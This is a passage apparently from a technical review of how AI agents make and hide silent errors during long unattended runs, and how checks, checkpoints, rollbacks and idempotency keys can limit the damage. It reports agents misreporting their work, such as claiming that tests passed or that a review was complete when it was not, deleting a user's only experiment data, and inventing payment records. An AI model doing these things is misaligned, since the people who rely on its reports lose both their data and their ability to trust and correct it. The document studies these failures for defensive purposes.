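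The same study found that in 26 of the 58 hand-made runs in the Who&When collection, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The log clearly showed the crash, but someone who read only the answer would not have known about it.

### What the two studies have in common

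The two studies used different tasks and agents but found broadly similar patterns of failure. Errors usually begin early. The agent often has the information it needs to avoid or correct them, but its attempted repairs tend to leave the original mistake in place. Claude models helped produce the labels in both studies, so the findings are less independent than they appear.

Zhao and colleagues marked the first visible sign of an error, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the distance from the error to the final wrong output or the end of the run. That distance had a median of 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. It isn't a measure of how long the error stayed hidden, because in many of these runs evidence against the error had appeared well before that endpoint.

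Both studies used short benchmark tasks, counted steps instead of hours, and looked mainly at runs that failed. The focus on failures is a serious limitation here because a reviewer is likely to accept a run in the morning if it passes every test, even if it contains a subtle error. Neither study reports how common such runs are.

Rahman and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their 2,518 runs include successful ones. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs that had passed. About three quarters of the 65 were irreversible. In one run that still counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

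Their results also suggest that recovering from a mistake depends on feedback from the environment. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks, where failing tests often exposed the problem, but only 19% of terminal tasks. The researchers call these contrasts directional because the samples were small. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. About 43% of failures had no single turning point because the work got worse gradually, so their detection latency has no clear starting time.

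### Longer runs and newer models

Zhang and colleagues annotated much longer logs, from 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 recorded steps each. A median of 48 steps followed the original error, and more than 100 steps followed it in 28.4% of the runs. They warn that these counts measure activity after the error, not how long the error took to become visible.

These runs had a median length of 145 steps and seem to have gone wrong later, relative to their length, than those in the two main studies, although the medians alone can't confirm this. *LongRCA Bench* counts only errors that remained unrepaired at the end, which may partly explain the difference. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that first errors concentrate early in a run, but Rahman and colleagues found them spread over a wide range of steps. This evidence suggests that checking only the first hour of an overnight run would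 be unreliable.

One of the long logs contains a clear example of a silent error. Several agents were planning a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 74 of 223, an agent recorded a lodging price of $317 a night as the total for two nights. The search results did not show whether the price was per night, so the mistake was not visible there. A verifier approved the budget and later rechecked the lodging without noticing the error. Near the end, the managing agent corrected another sum in the same budget, from $357 to $257, but left the lodging price unchanged. At the correct price, flights and lodging came to $1,230, which was over budget before any food.

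Newer models still make such errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 619 failed runs of six agents, including agents based on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks took more than 60 steps on average and often involved several desktop programs. Most failures began with the agent misreading something, planning badly or stopping at the wrong time. These mistakes did not show for a median of 17 steps, and 60% showed only at the final step. In one run, an agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and invented charges instead. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post.

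Hu and colleagues then restarted the failed runs from points between 0 and 25 steps after the error and let the same agent continue. Without a hint, the agents noticed that something was wrong in 19.8% to 37.7% of restarts. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks from a clean start, compared with 5.1% for the weakest model, but its lead in noticing inherited errors was smaller, at 37.7% of restarts compared with 20.2%. When restarted 25 steps after the error, with the screenshot of it no longer in view, no agent recovered unaided.

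Hints from outside helped some runs recover. The three strongest models recovered in 18.0% of restarts without help, in 24.3% when told that an error existed, and in 36.8% when told where it was. Specific hints helped more, but most runs failed even with them.

### From steps to hours

None of these studies measures errors in clock time. In the run with the renamed chat account, 98 agent actions took 22 minutes, a rough rate of 13 seconds each. At that rate, the nine steps between the median error and the median first sign in Zhao and colleagues' data would take two minutes, though this is again a difference of medians and so only a rough guide. But errors may stay hidden for longer in longer runs. Nine steps are a third of the median failed run, and the same share of a nine-hour overnight run would be three hours.

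In the nightly example from the previous section, an error made at 23:30 would first show at 23:32 under one assumption and at 02:30 under the other. The difference matters only if an automatic check or another agent can respond during the night, because the 09:00 review comes after both times.

Records of everyday use also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early, and this share grew over time even as objections became rarer overall. The method counts an error only if the developer complained about it in the chat, so researchers have to plant errors themselves to measure how often errors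 go unnoticed.

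## Fault-injection tests: what agents notice and what they report

In a fault-injection test, the experimenter breaks something at a known step of a run and records what the agent does next. Because the experimenter knows where the fault is, they can count errors the agent never mentions as misses. But the faults are artificial, so these tests can't show how often such errors arise in real work.

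### Wrong values that look right

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in simulated services, including a file system, a travel-booking site and a trading platform. A layer of software between the agent and its tools injected at most one fault per trial, usually near the start. It could make a tool time out, remove a tool, or reject a call as if someone had renamed a parameter, each of which produced an error message. It could also let a call succeed but silently alter the result, for instance by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

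A language model then read the tool's result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched Kraishan's in 86% of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| "Tool unavailable" error | 273 | 91.2% |
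| "Unknown parameter" error | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems, whatever the error was, but only 58.8% of the wrong values. The 58.8% is probably too high, because agents also treated 26.8% of the correct results as problems. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the trials with wrong values, they noticed only about 44% of those values. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% is also wide, running from 46% to 71%.

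These figures cover only errors that agents noticed immediately. An agent that realised its mistake three steps later, or noticed it but wrote nothing, would count as having missed it. The trials ended after at most 15 tool calls, so they can't show whether an agent working all night would eventually find the error.

Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated service with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3% of cases, and runs with a wrong value matched in 60.4%, which is within ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. The layer changed only what the agent read and left the stored data intact, so the agent could give a wrong number in its answer while the service's final state remained correct, and an automatic test of that state would not catch the error.

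### Reasoning models and instructions to check

Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Kraishan compared each with the ordinary version from the same family on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered about equally often. Most of the gap in noticing came from the Qwen3 family, and the difference for DeepSeek was not statistically significant. These results cover only three pairs of older models, so they aren't conclusive, but they give no reason to assume that a reasoning model is safer to leave alone overnight.

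Asking for more care did not help either. In 480 of the trials, Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values, compared with 60.6% without this instruction.

Forcing a check may work better than requesting one. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a pilot in which two models received corrupted tool results while solving mathematics problems. Both recovered every time the harness made them reconsider. When checking was optional, they did well if they checked, but they often didn't. The pilot used only 31 problems, all easy enough to solve without the tool, so the perfect score may not carry over to harder work. Still, for an overnight run it seems wiser to build the check into the harness than to add another sentence to the instruction.

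### What the agent's summary leaves out

When an agent notices a fault, the person who checks the run in the morning benefits only if the agent reports it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, logs and closing summaries in 5,851 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

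Coverage is this low partly because the method matched each claim in a summary to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, so even an honest summary could cover no more than about 7% of the actions. A more useful finding is that summaries were only 1.6 percentage points less complete when the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code, so an incomplete summary is a weak sign that the code has problems.

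Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and the further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in its summary resembled the plan instead of the log. When an agent kept to its plan, the sequence followed the log. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that any particular claim was false, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found false claims by hand. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

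Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count unsupported claims automatically, but the attempt failed. A model classified 35.3% of the claims as unsupported, but it agreed poorly with a human reader (a kappa of 0.185), mostly because it counted too many claims as supported. They draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better count. One researcher compared 435 summaries from the same collection with the logs, and another verified the labels. Of these summaries, 37.2% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 13.1% contained three or more.

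The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, often amid real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. Someone who saw the passing tests or the healthy site would have had little reason to doubt either report.

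Once a user objected, dealing with the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Repairs after an overnight run could well take longer.

An admission of failure seems much more reliable than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for such reports could still be above 10%. Even so, a reader short of time can probably trust the reports that admit problems and check those that claim success.

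### Claims of a complete review

Agents also overclaim when the only thing that has gone wrong is that they stopped reading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The five tasks ranged from a security audit to checking mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, and every collection was small enough to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

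A file counted as touched if one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
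|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files out and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files out without mentioning it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they warned the reader. The last row shows a more dangerous case, because the reader has been told that everything was checked. Even the agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects, often because they had read only part of a file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% otherwise.

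So most of the missed defects came from incomplete reading, which is easy to measure. Without asking a model to judge anything, a harness could count the files and lines that the agent opened and print the totals above its summary, so that readers would notice when the agent hadn't read everything.

Handing parts of the work to other agents didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate. Most models then covered more files, but when the review was still incomplete, the agent didn't say so in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

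The researchers designed the tasks to make thoroughness difficult, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore not a rate for everyday work. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage.

### Second AI checkers and shared blind spots

Many overnight setups have another model review the work before a person sees it, but the reviewer can make the same mistake. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can write the same error into both a program and its tests, so the tests pass. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), having a separate agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misunderstanding, for example by reading the first agent's code or explanations.

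*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports that checks agents wrote for their own programs missed 59% of failures in a blind test based on the video game Seaquest and 95% in another environment, AppWorld. Results varied widely, and in a third environment one set of checks caught all eight failures.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model reviews work better than the model that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In one comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions found 64 between them (42.7%).

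But the two models still tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they should have found about 96 together. The nightly example above assumed independence, so adding a second reviewer raised the catch rate from 0.4 to 0.64. With as much overlap as in Song's data, the rate would be about 0.57, and the expected latency would be about 28 hours instead of 23. A second reviewer is still worth having, since the expected latency with only one is 45.5 hours.

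It's less clear that the benefit comes from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and chance could explain that difference. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also reports that other runs of the mixed pair found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and that nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to planted errors. About 70% of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error, although some may have been real defects. Working through them in the morning could be a burden for the person checking the run.

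Changing the vendor doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that models from different vendors make correlated errors and that models used as judges prefer their own output. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which one copy of a model handed work to another. Both copies failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model reduced this correlation, but changing only the vendor did not.

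Wang and colleagues point out that a verifier often works from the same information as the agent it checks. Outside evidence seems to help more than a model's review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models reviewing finished code did barely better than chance. But when coding agents learned from an outside check that verification had failed and got one more attempt, their success rate rose by 1 to 22 percentage points. Restarting the agents without telling them this did not help. The extra attempt also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the rate at which agents broke things that had worked.

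The log can serve as outside evidence for checking a summary. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a model from the autumn of 2026, the summaries and logs from their sample. It caught 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87.0% when asked to go through the claims one by one using a list of common error types. In the second case, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This was much better than the model judge's result in the study of plans and summaries, though the two tasks differed.

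This kind of check could run before morning and mark the doubtful sentences in the summary. But it tests whether the agent described its work accurately, not whether the work is right. If an agent misreads a tax-inclusive price and then accurately reports the total it calculated, the summary matches the log and the check misses the error.

### Damage over many edits

A document that an agent edits repeatedly can deteriorate without any single request failing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out, so any difference from the original is damage. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back in date order. The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, on real documents from 52 fields of work.

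The three best models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) damaged about 25% of the content on average. Across all 19 models tested, the average was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Giving four of OpenAI's models tools for reading files and running code made their results slightly worse, though the harness was basic.

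Most of the damage came in sudden drops, even though the averages look like slow decay. About 80% of the total loss came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points on a 100-point similarity scale. Among the three best models, 38% to 55% of sequences had at least one such drop. A good early score was therefore weak evidence that later scores would be good. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.

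Weaker models mainly deleted content, whereas the strongest mainly altered it. A missing page is fairly easy to notice, but a ledger with the right number of entries and a few wrong amounts looks normal. Comparing each version with the previous one would presumably expose many of the large drops soon after they happen. Nobody in the experiment compared versions or corrected anything between edits, so the results describe damage without review.

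### Results for models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Kraishan's fault-injection test, Song's comparison of reviewers or the document-editing test on the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, since OpenAI's score on the editing test rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. The evidence on overclaiming is more recent, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 have also had successors.

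The research group Epoch AI has tested some of those successors on tasks from its own work, graded by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The tests don't involve planted faults, but they show what current models still get wrong. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

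A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

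These faults are silent because no test fails when a research note leads with the wrong finding. Epoch's graders found them by checking the work closely against a detailed standard, and a person with several finished runs to read may not have time to do that. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking an agent which of its results need a second look is unlikely to save much time.

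## Checkpoints and rollback: models and tests

A checkpoint is a saved state of a run. Restoring that state and discarding what came after is called a rollback. A rollback can limit the loss when someone finds an error hours later, but only if a complete checkpoint from before the error still exists.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

An agent's state includes the files it has edited, any databases it has changed, its context (the conversation so far) and the notes it keeps as memory. A checkpoint has to capture all of them at the same moment. If a rollback returns the files to their 23:00 state but leaves the context as it was at 04:00, the agent will act as if five hours of deleted work still existed. If it returns only the context, the agent will find changes it has no record of making.

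*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the context and the workspace files together every time the model makes a decision. A rollback reverts later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones, but it doesn't change anything outside the workspace.

Some well-known frameworks save less. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 checkpointing systems. One group, which includes the agent framework LangGraph, saves only the framework's own records, such as the conversation, the agent's memory and the pending steps, and leaves out the workspace. LangGraph keeps all old checkpoints by default, but restoring one doesn't bring back an overwritten file. According to *ACRFence* (2026), the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit warns that its rewind function cannot undo external side effects. The paper also lists a problem in the coding tool Cursor,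 where an undo reverted the work of unrelated agents. Agents that share a workspace overnight could lose work this way.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Git, the standard tool for storing versions of code, on five scripted agent failures, with 15 trials for each method. After the usual commands for restoring files, a median of 73 differences from the original state remained, and the work could not continue correctly in any trial. These commands restore only files that Git tracks, so new files stayed behind. Adding a command that deletes untracked files raised the success rate to 12 of 15, but Git still failed to restore some changed file permissions. Their own system, Cordon, passed all 15 trials. The researchers chose the failures themselves, so the scores are weak evidence of how often Git fails in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to test a rollback before relying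 on it.

### Why a checkpoint needs a check

A checkpoint does not detect errors by itself. If the agent misreads a price at 22:00 and the harness saves its state at 23:00, the checkpoint contains the wrong price, and rolling back to 23:00 restores it.

Engineers who run supercomputers have studied unnoticed errors for years, because cosmic radiation or overheating can flip a bit in memory while the program keeps running with a wrong number. In *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014) point out that a machine with 100,000 processing nodes would fail about every nine hours even if each node failed only once a century.

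They argue that keeping many old checkpoints is not enough. The copies take up storage, and the error may be older than all of them. Even with unlimited storage, nobody would know which checkpoint was the last good one, which they consider the most serious drawback. They propose checking the state immediately before saving it. The program saves a checkpoint if the check passes and otherwise returns to the previous checkpoint, which has already passed a check.

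The third drawback may be less serious for agents. A person who has found a wrong price knows what to look for in the older checkpoints. They can find the last clean one among 16 in about four checks by opening the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. During the night, however, the harness usually has no description of the error to search for.

### How far apart to place the checkpoints

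Checking more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo after an error. Let W be the hours of work between checkpoints, V the time a check takes, C the time a save takes, and r the number of silent errors per hour. We assume for now that a check finds every error.

Checking and saving add (V + C)/W hours to each hour of work. A silent error remains until the check at the end of its segment, so the agent has to redo all W hours, wherever in the segment the error occurred. With r errors per hour, this adds about rW. The total is

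overhead ≈ (V + C)/W + rW

The derivative with respect to W is −(V + C)/W² + r. Setting it to zero gives the best spacing:

W = √((V + C)/r)

*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, derives the same formula, with the mean time between errors in place of 1/r. The formula is an approximation that holds when checking and saving take much less time than the mean time between errors.

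Suppose an agent makes one silent error every ten hours, and a check and save together take six minutes. Then r and V + C are both 0.1, and the best spacing is √(0.1/0.1) = 1 hour.

| Work between checkpoints | Checking and saving | Redone work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 5% | 20% | 25% |
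| 4 hours | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

With hourly checkpoints, a nine-hour night yields about 7.5 hours of useful work. If the only check comes after nine hours of work, the work has an e^(−0.9), or 41%, chance of being error-free, and the agent needs almost two and a half attempts on average to succeed.

The error rate is the hardest of these numbers to know, but a rough estimate is enough. Someone who underestimates it by a factor of four will check every two hours instead of every hour, which raises the overhead only from 20% to 25%. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues also describe a rule that adjusts the spacing during the run to keep the time spent on checkpoints equal to the expected time spent redoing work. The two are equal at the best spacing, as the table shows.

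The Young/Daly formula, W = √(2C/r), is the classical way to choose the spacing between checkpoints when the errors are crashes. A crash is noticed at once, without a separate check, and happens on average halfway through a segment, so the agent redoes only W/2 hours of work. If each save takes six minutes and there is one crash every ten hours, the best spacing is about 85 minutes and the overhead is 14%. Silent errors call for closer checkpoints because each one wastes a whole segment.

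Saving an agent's state is often much faster than checking it. Copying changed files may take less than a second, while a full set of tests or a review by a second model can take minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) recommends saving several checkpoints per check when saving is much faster. After a failed check, the program can try the intermediate checkpoints before going back to the last verified one. When checking is fast and saving is slow, it is better to run extra checks between saves. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues calculate that two extra checks per segment are worthwhile when a check takes no more than a third as long as a save.

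All these formulas assume that errors arrive at a constant rate. If the rate falls during a run, checkpoints should start close together and get further apart. The annotated logs give conflicting evidence on whether agents' errors concentrate early, so even spacing is a reasonable default.

### How many checkpoints to keep

Checks during the night have to be automatic, and they miss errors. Song's results for single AI reviews make a catch rate of c = 0.4 plausible here too.

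Suppose the harness keeps only the k most recent checkpoints. Each time a check misses an existing error, the harness saves another corrupt checkpoint and deletes the oldest one. After k misses in a row, every remaining checkpoint is corrupt. If each check has the same chance of finding the error regardless of earlier misses, the probability of this is

(1 − c)^k

With c = 0.4 and k = 5, the probability is 0.6⁵, or about 8% for each error. Keeping ten checkpoints reduces it to 0.6%. With a catch rate of 0.8, three checkpoints are enough to bring it below 1%.

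These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. With the earlier mix of easy and hard errors, whose catch rates also average 0.4, the chance that all five checkpoints are corrupt rises from 8% to about 30%, and getting it below 1% takes 38 checkpoints. A fixed set of tests can be worse. If the tests cover 40% of possible errors, the other 60% will pass every time, however many checkpoints the harness keeps.

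It therefore seems sensible to keep all of a night's checkpoints, at least for text and code, where storage is cheap. Some should also be kept past the first morning review. If a reviewer rechecks the same work every morning and has a 40% chance of catching the error each time, it takes six nightly checkpoints to bring the chance of losing the last clean one below 5%.

Errors can also surface by themselves after a random delay. Aupy and colleagues show that, if someone can tell when the error began, the average delay doesn't change the best spacing between checkpoints, because that time is lost on every error whatever the spacing. But it affects how many checkpoints to keep. With hourly checkpoints and an average delay of four hours, the chance under their model that an error is older than every stored checkpoint is at most 37% with five checkpoints and at most 5% with 13.

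Missed errors also shorten the best spacing. If checks are independent, catching an error takes 1/c checks on average, so redone work rises from rW to rW/c and the best spacing becomes √(c(V + C)/r). In the example, this means a checkpoint every 38 minutes and a total overhead of about 32%, provided the harness can find the last clean checkpoint. An error made shortly before the agent stops gets only one check, so the morning reviewer will probably have to find it.

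If one check in ten raises a false alarm and the harness rolls back every time, the agent redoes roughly another tenth of its work. Most of the findings in Song's test matched no planted error, so rolling back automatically on every finding could leave an agent repeating work all night and making little progress. A failed test with a known correct answer is a better trigger for rollback.

### What happens when an agent resumes

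Restoring a checkpoint would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. This is mainly because an agent returned to the same context may well make the same mistake again, whereas a supercomputer that repeats a calculation is unlikely to suffer the same bit flip twice.

AgentRewind tries to prevent this by having the agent write a note before a rollback. The note records what the agent has learned from the failed attempt, such as which ideas proved wrong, and the system adds it to the restored context. Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program showed it the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement.

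| What GPT-5.4 could do after a failed submission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Roll back files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Roll back files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Roll back files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Roll back context only, with a note | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. The worst restored the context but left the changed files in place, so the agent worked in an environment that didn't match its memory.

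One task shows why a precise rollback can be better than a repair. The agent had to fix a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. A wrong setting in the catalogue program overwrote the six files. An agent that could only continue created new malformed files whose contents differed from the originals. Another agent started over after each failure, which restored the files but discarded its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and completed the task.

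The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the team had not built, where AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a harder test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly and compared AgentRewind with simply continuing on copies of each run. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, and continuing rescued 8%. In the main test, the agent used a reliable program to learn that its work was wrong. A silent error would have given it no reason to roll back, so the results measure recovery after an error is detected.

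### Actions that happen twice

A rollback doesn't undo external effects, so a restored agent may repeat them. If an agent pays an invoice at 01:10 and the harness then restores a checkpoint from 01:00, the restored context has no record of the payment, and the agent may pay again. In LangGraph, everything after the chosen checkpoint runs again, including calls to outside tools. *ACRFence* reports that a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem and called it architecturally difficult to fix.

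The same thing can happen without a rollback. If a payment service carries out a request but its reply gets lost, the agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the payment went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 trials with simulated services for payments, email, tickets and similar work.

When the stronger models could look up what had happened, they almost always did so before retrying. They duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose confirmation had been lost. But when the original request was still on its way, they found nothing, sent it again and caused a duplicate in 56% of trials. The duplicate rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

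Better reasoning can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Li compares a lost request with a delayed one, which look identical to the agent. The agent must eventually resend a lost request to finish the job, but resending a delayed one produces a duplicate if the original arrives after the new request. Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. An agent working overnight has time to wait, but in a simulation with delays of up to two hours, even assuming a limit of one hour left duplicates in 16% of trials.

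The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. The service carries out a request with a given label at most once, so the agent can safely repeat it with the same label. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the models usually used them, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

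A rollback can defeat the protection that unique keys, such as reference numbers, give against repeated actions. *ACRFence* describes a restored agent that generates a new reference number for a bank transfer, so the bank treats the second transfer as a new one. The harness should therefore store the keys and a list of completed actions outside the state that it rolls back.

Automatic retries by the software around the agent are especially risky. In Li's trials, they raised the duplicate rate to 50%, because the software repeated each request before any sign of a problem reached the model. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates across 12 business workflows in which the confirmation of an action was lost. With simple retries, two small Llama models produced duplicates in 53% of trials, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 produced them in 58%. When every service accepted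 idempotency keys, the two newer models produced no duplicates and completed 97% of the workflows they could complete when there was no fault.

Neither retries nor keys rescued any runs of four workflows that a fault interrupted halfway through, such as a database change that was only partly applied. Checking the state before retrying rescued 26% of the runs, all in one cloud workflow. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the next attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

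Such damage also occurs without injected faults. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's own code failed after making some of its intended changes, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. In 30 of 143 cases, this recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an earlier action, while others deleted user data or ordered the wrong product. A search for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm.

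These errors are easy to miss in the morning. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task complete in 90% of the trials that contained a duplicate. A reviewer would be better off working from a list of all external actions, taken from the services' own records, than from the agent's summary.

### Compensating for external effects

When a rollback can't remove an external effect, a compensating action may counteract it, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for an order. Database researchers call a sequence of steps, each paired with a compensating action, a saga. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed, usually in reverse order.

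A compensating action is a new event and doesn't erase the first one. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer did pay twice for a while. The compensation can also go wrong. An agent that refunds the original charge as well as the duplicate leaves the invoice unpaid, and the refund can time out.

A harness therefore needs a record of the compensating action, and of any deadline for using it, before the run starts. It also needs the service's identifier for the original action so that it cancels the right order. There is little evidence on how well agents do this. *UndoBench* left checkpoints and compensating actions out of its main comparison because the researchers could not take snapshots of outside payment services and had no registered compensating actions to use.

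For effects that later actions can't adequately undo, Cordon holds outgoing actions in an outbox and file changes in a temporary copy until it has checked the whole task. If the check fails, it discards both. Cordon records each action it sends and doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action, such as leaking a password or deleting many files. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. But these actions broke rules that the researchers had written in advance, and an invoice with a plausible wrong price might not break any. When set to ask for approval, Cordon made 45 requests in the 45 workflows, and each request would stall an overnight run.

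## Canary outputs: planted tasks with known answers

A canary output is an agent's answer to a task that has a known correct answer and was planted among its ordinary tasks. If the answer is wrong, there may be a fault in the model, its tools or its instructions, and the real work done around the same time is suspect too. A wrong answer is therefore a good trigger for a rollback. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once carried to warn them of poisonous gas.

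The word "canary" has two other common meanings in computing, and neither is a way to check whether an agent's work is correct. In a canary release, a company tries a change on a few users before releasing it to everyone. A canary string is distinctive text planted in data so that its later appearance reveals a leak. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses such strings to audit methods for keeping the examples in a model's prompt private.

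Tasks with known answers, mixed into the agent's work, show whether the agent has developed a fault. Errors planted in the morning's batch of outputs measure the fraction of errors that the human reviewer catches, which is p in the latency formula.

### How many canaries it takes

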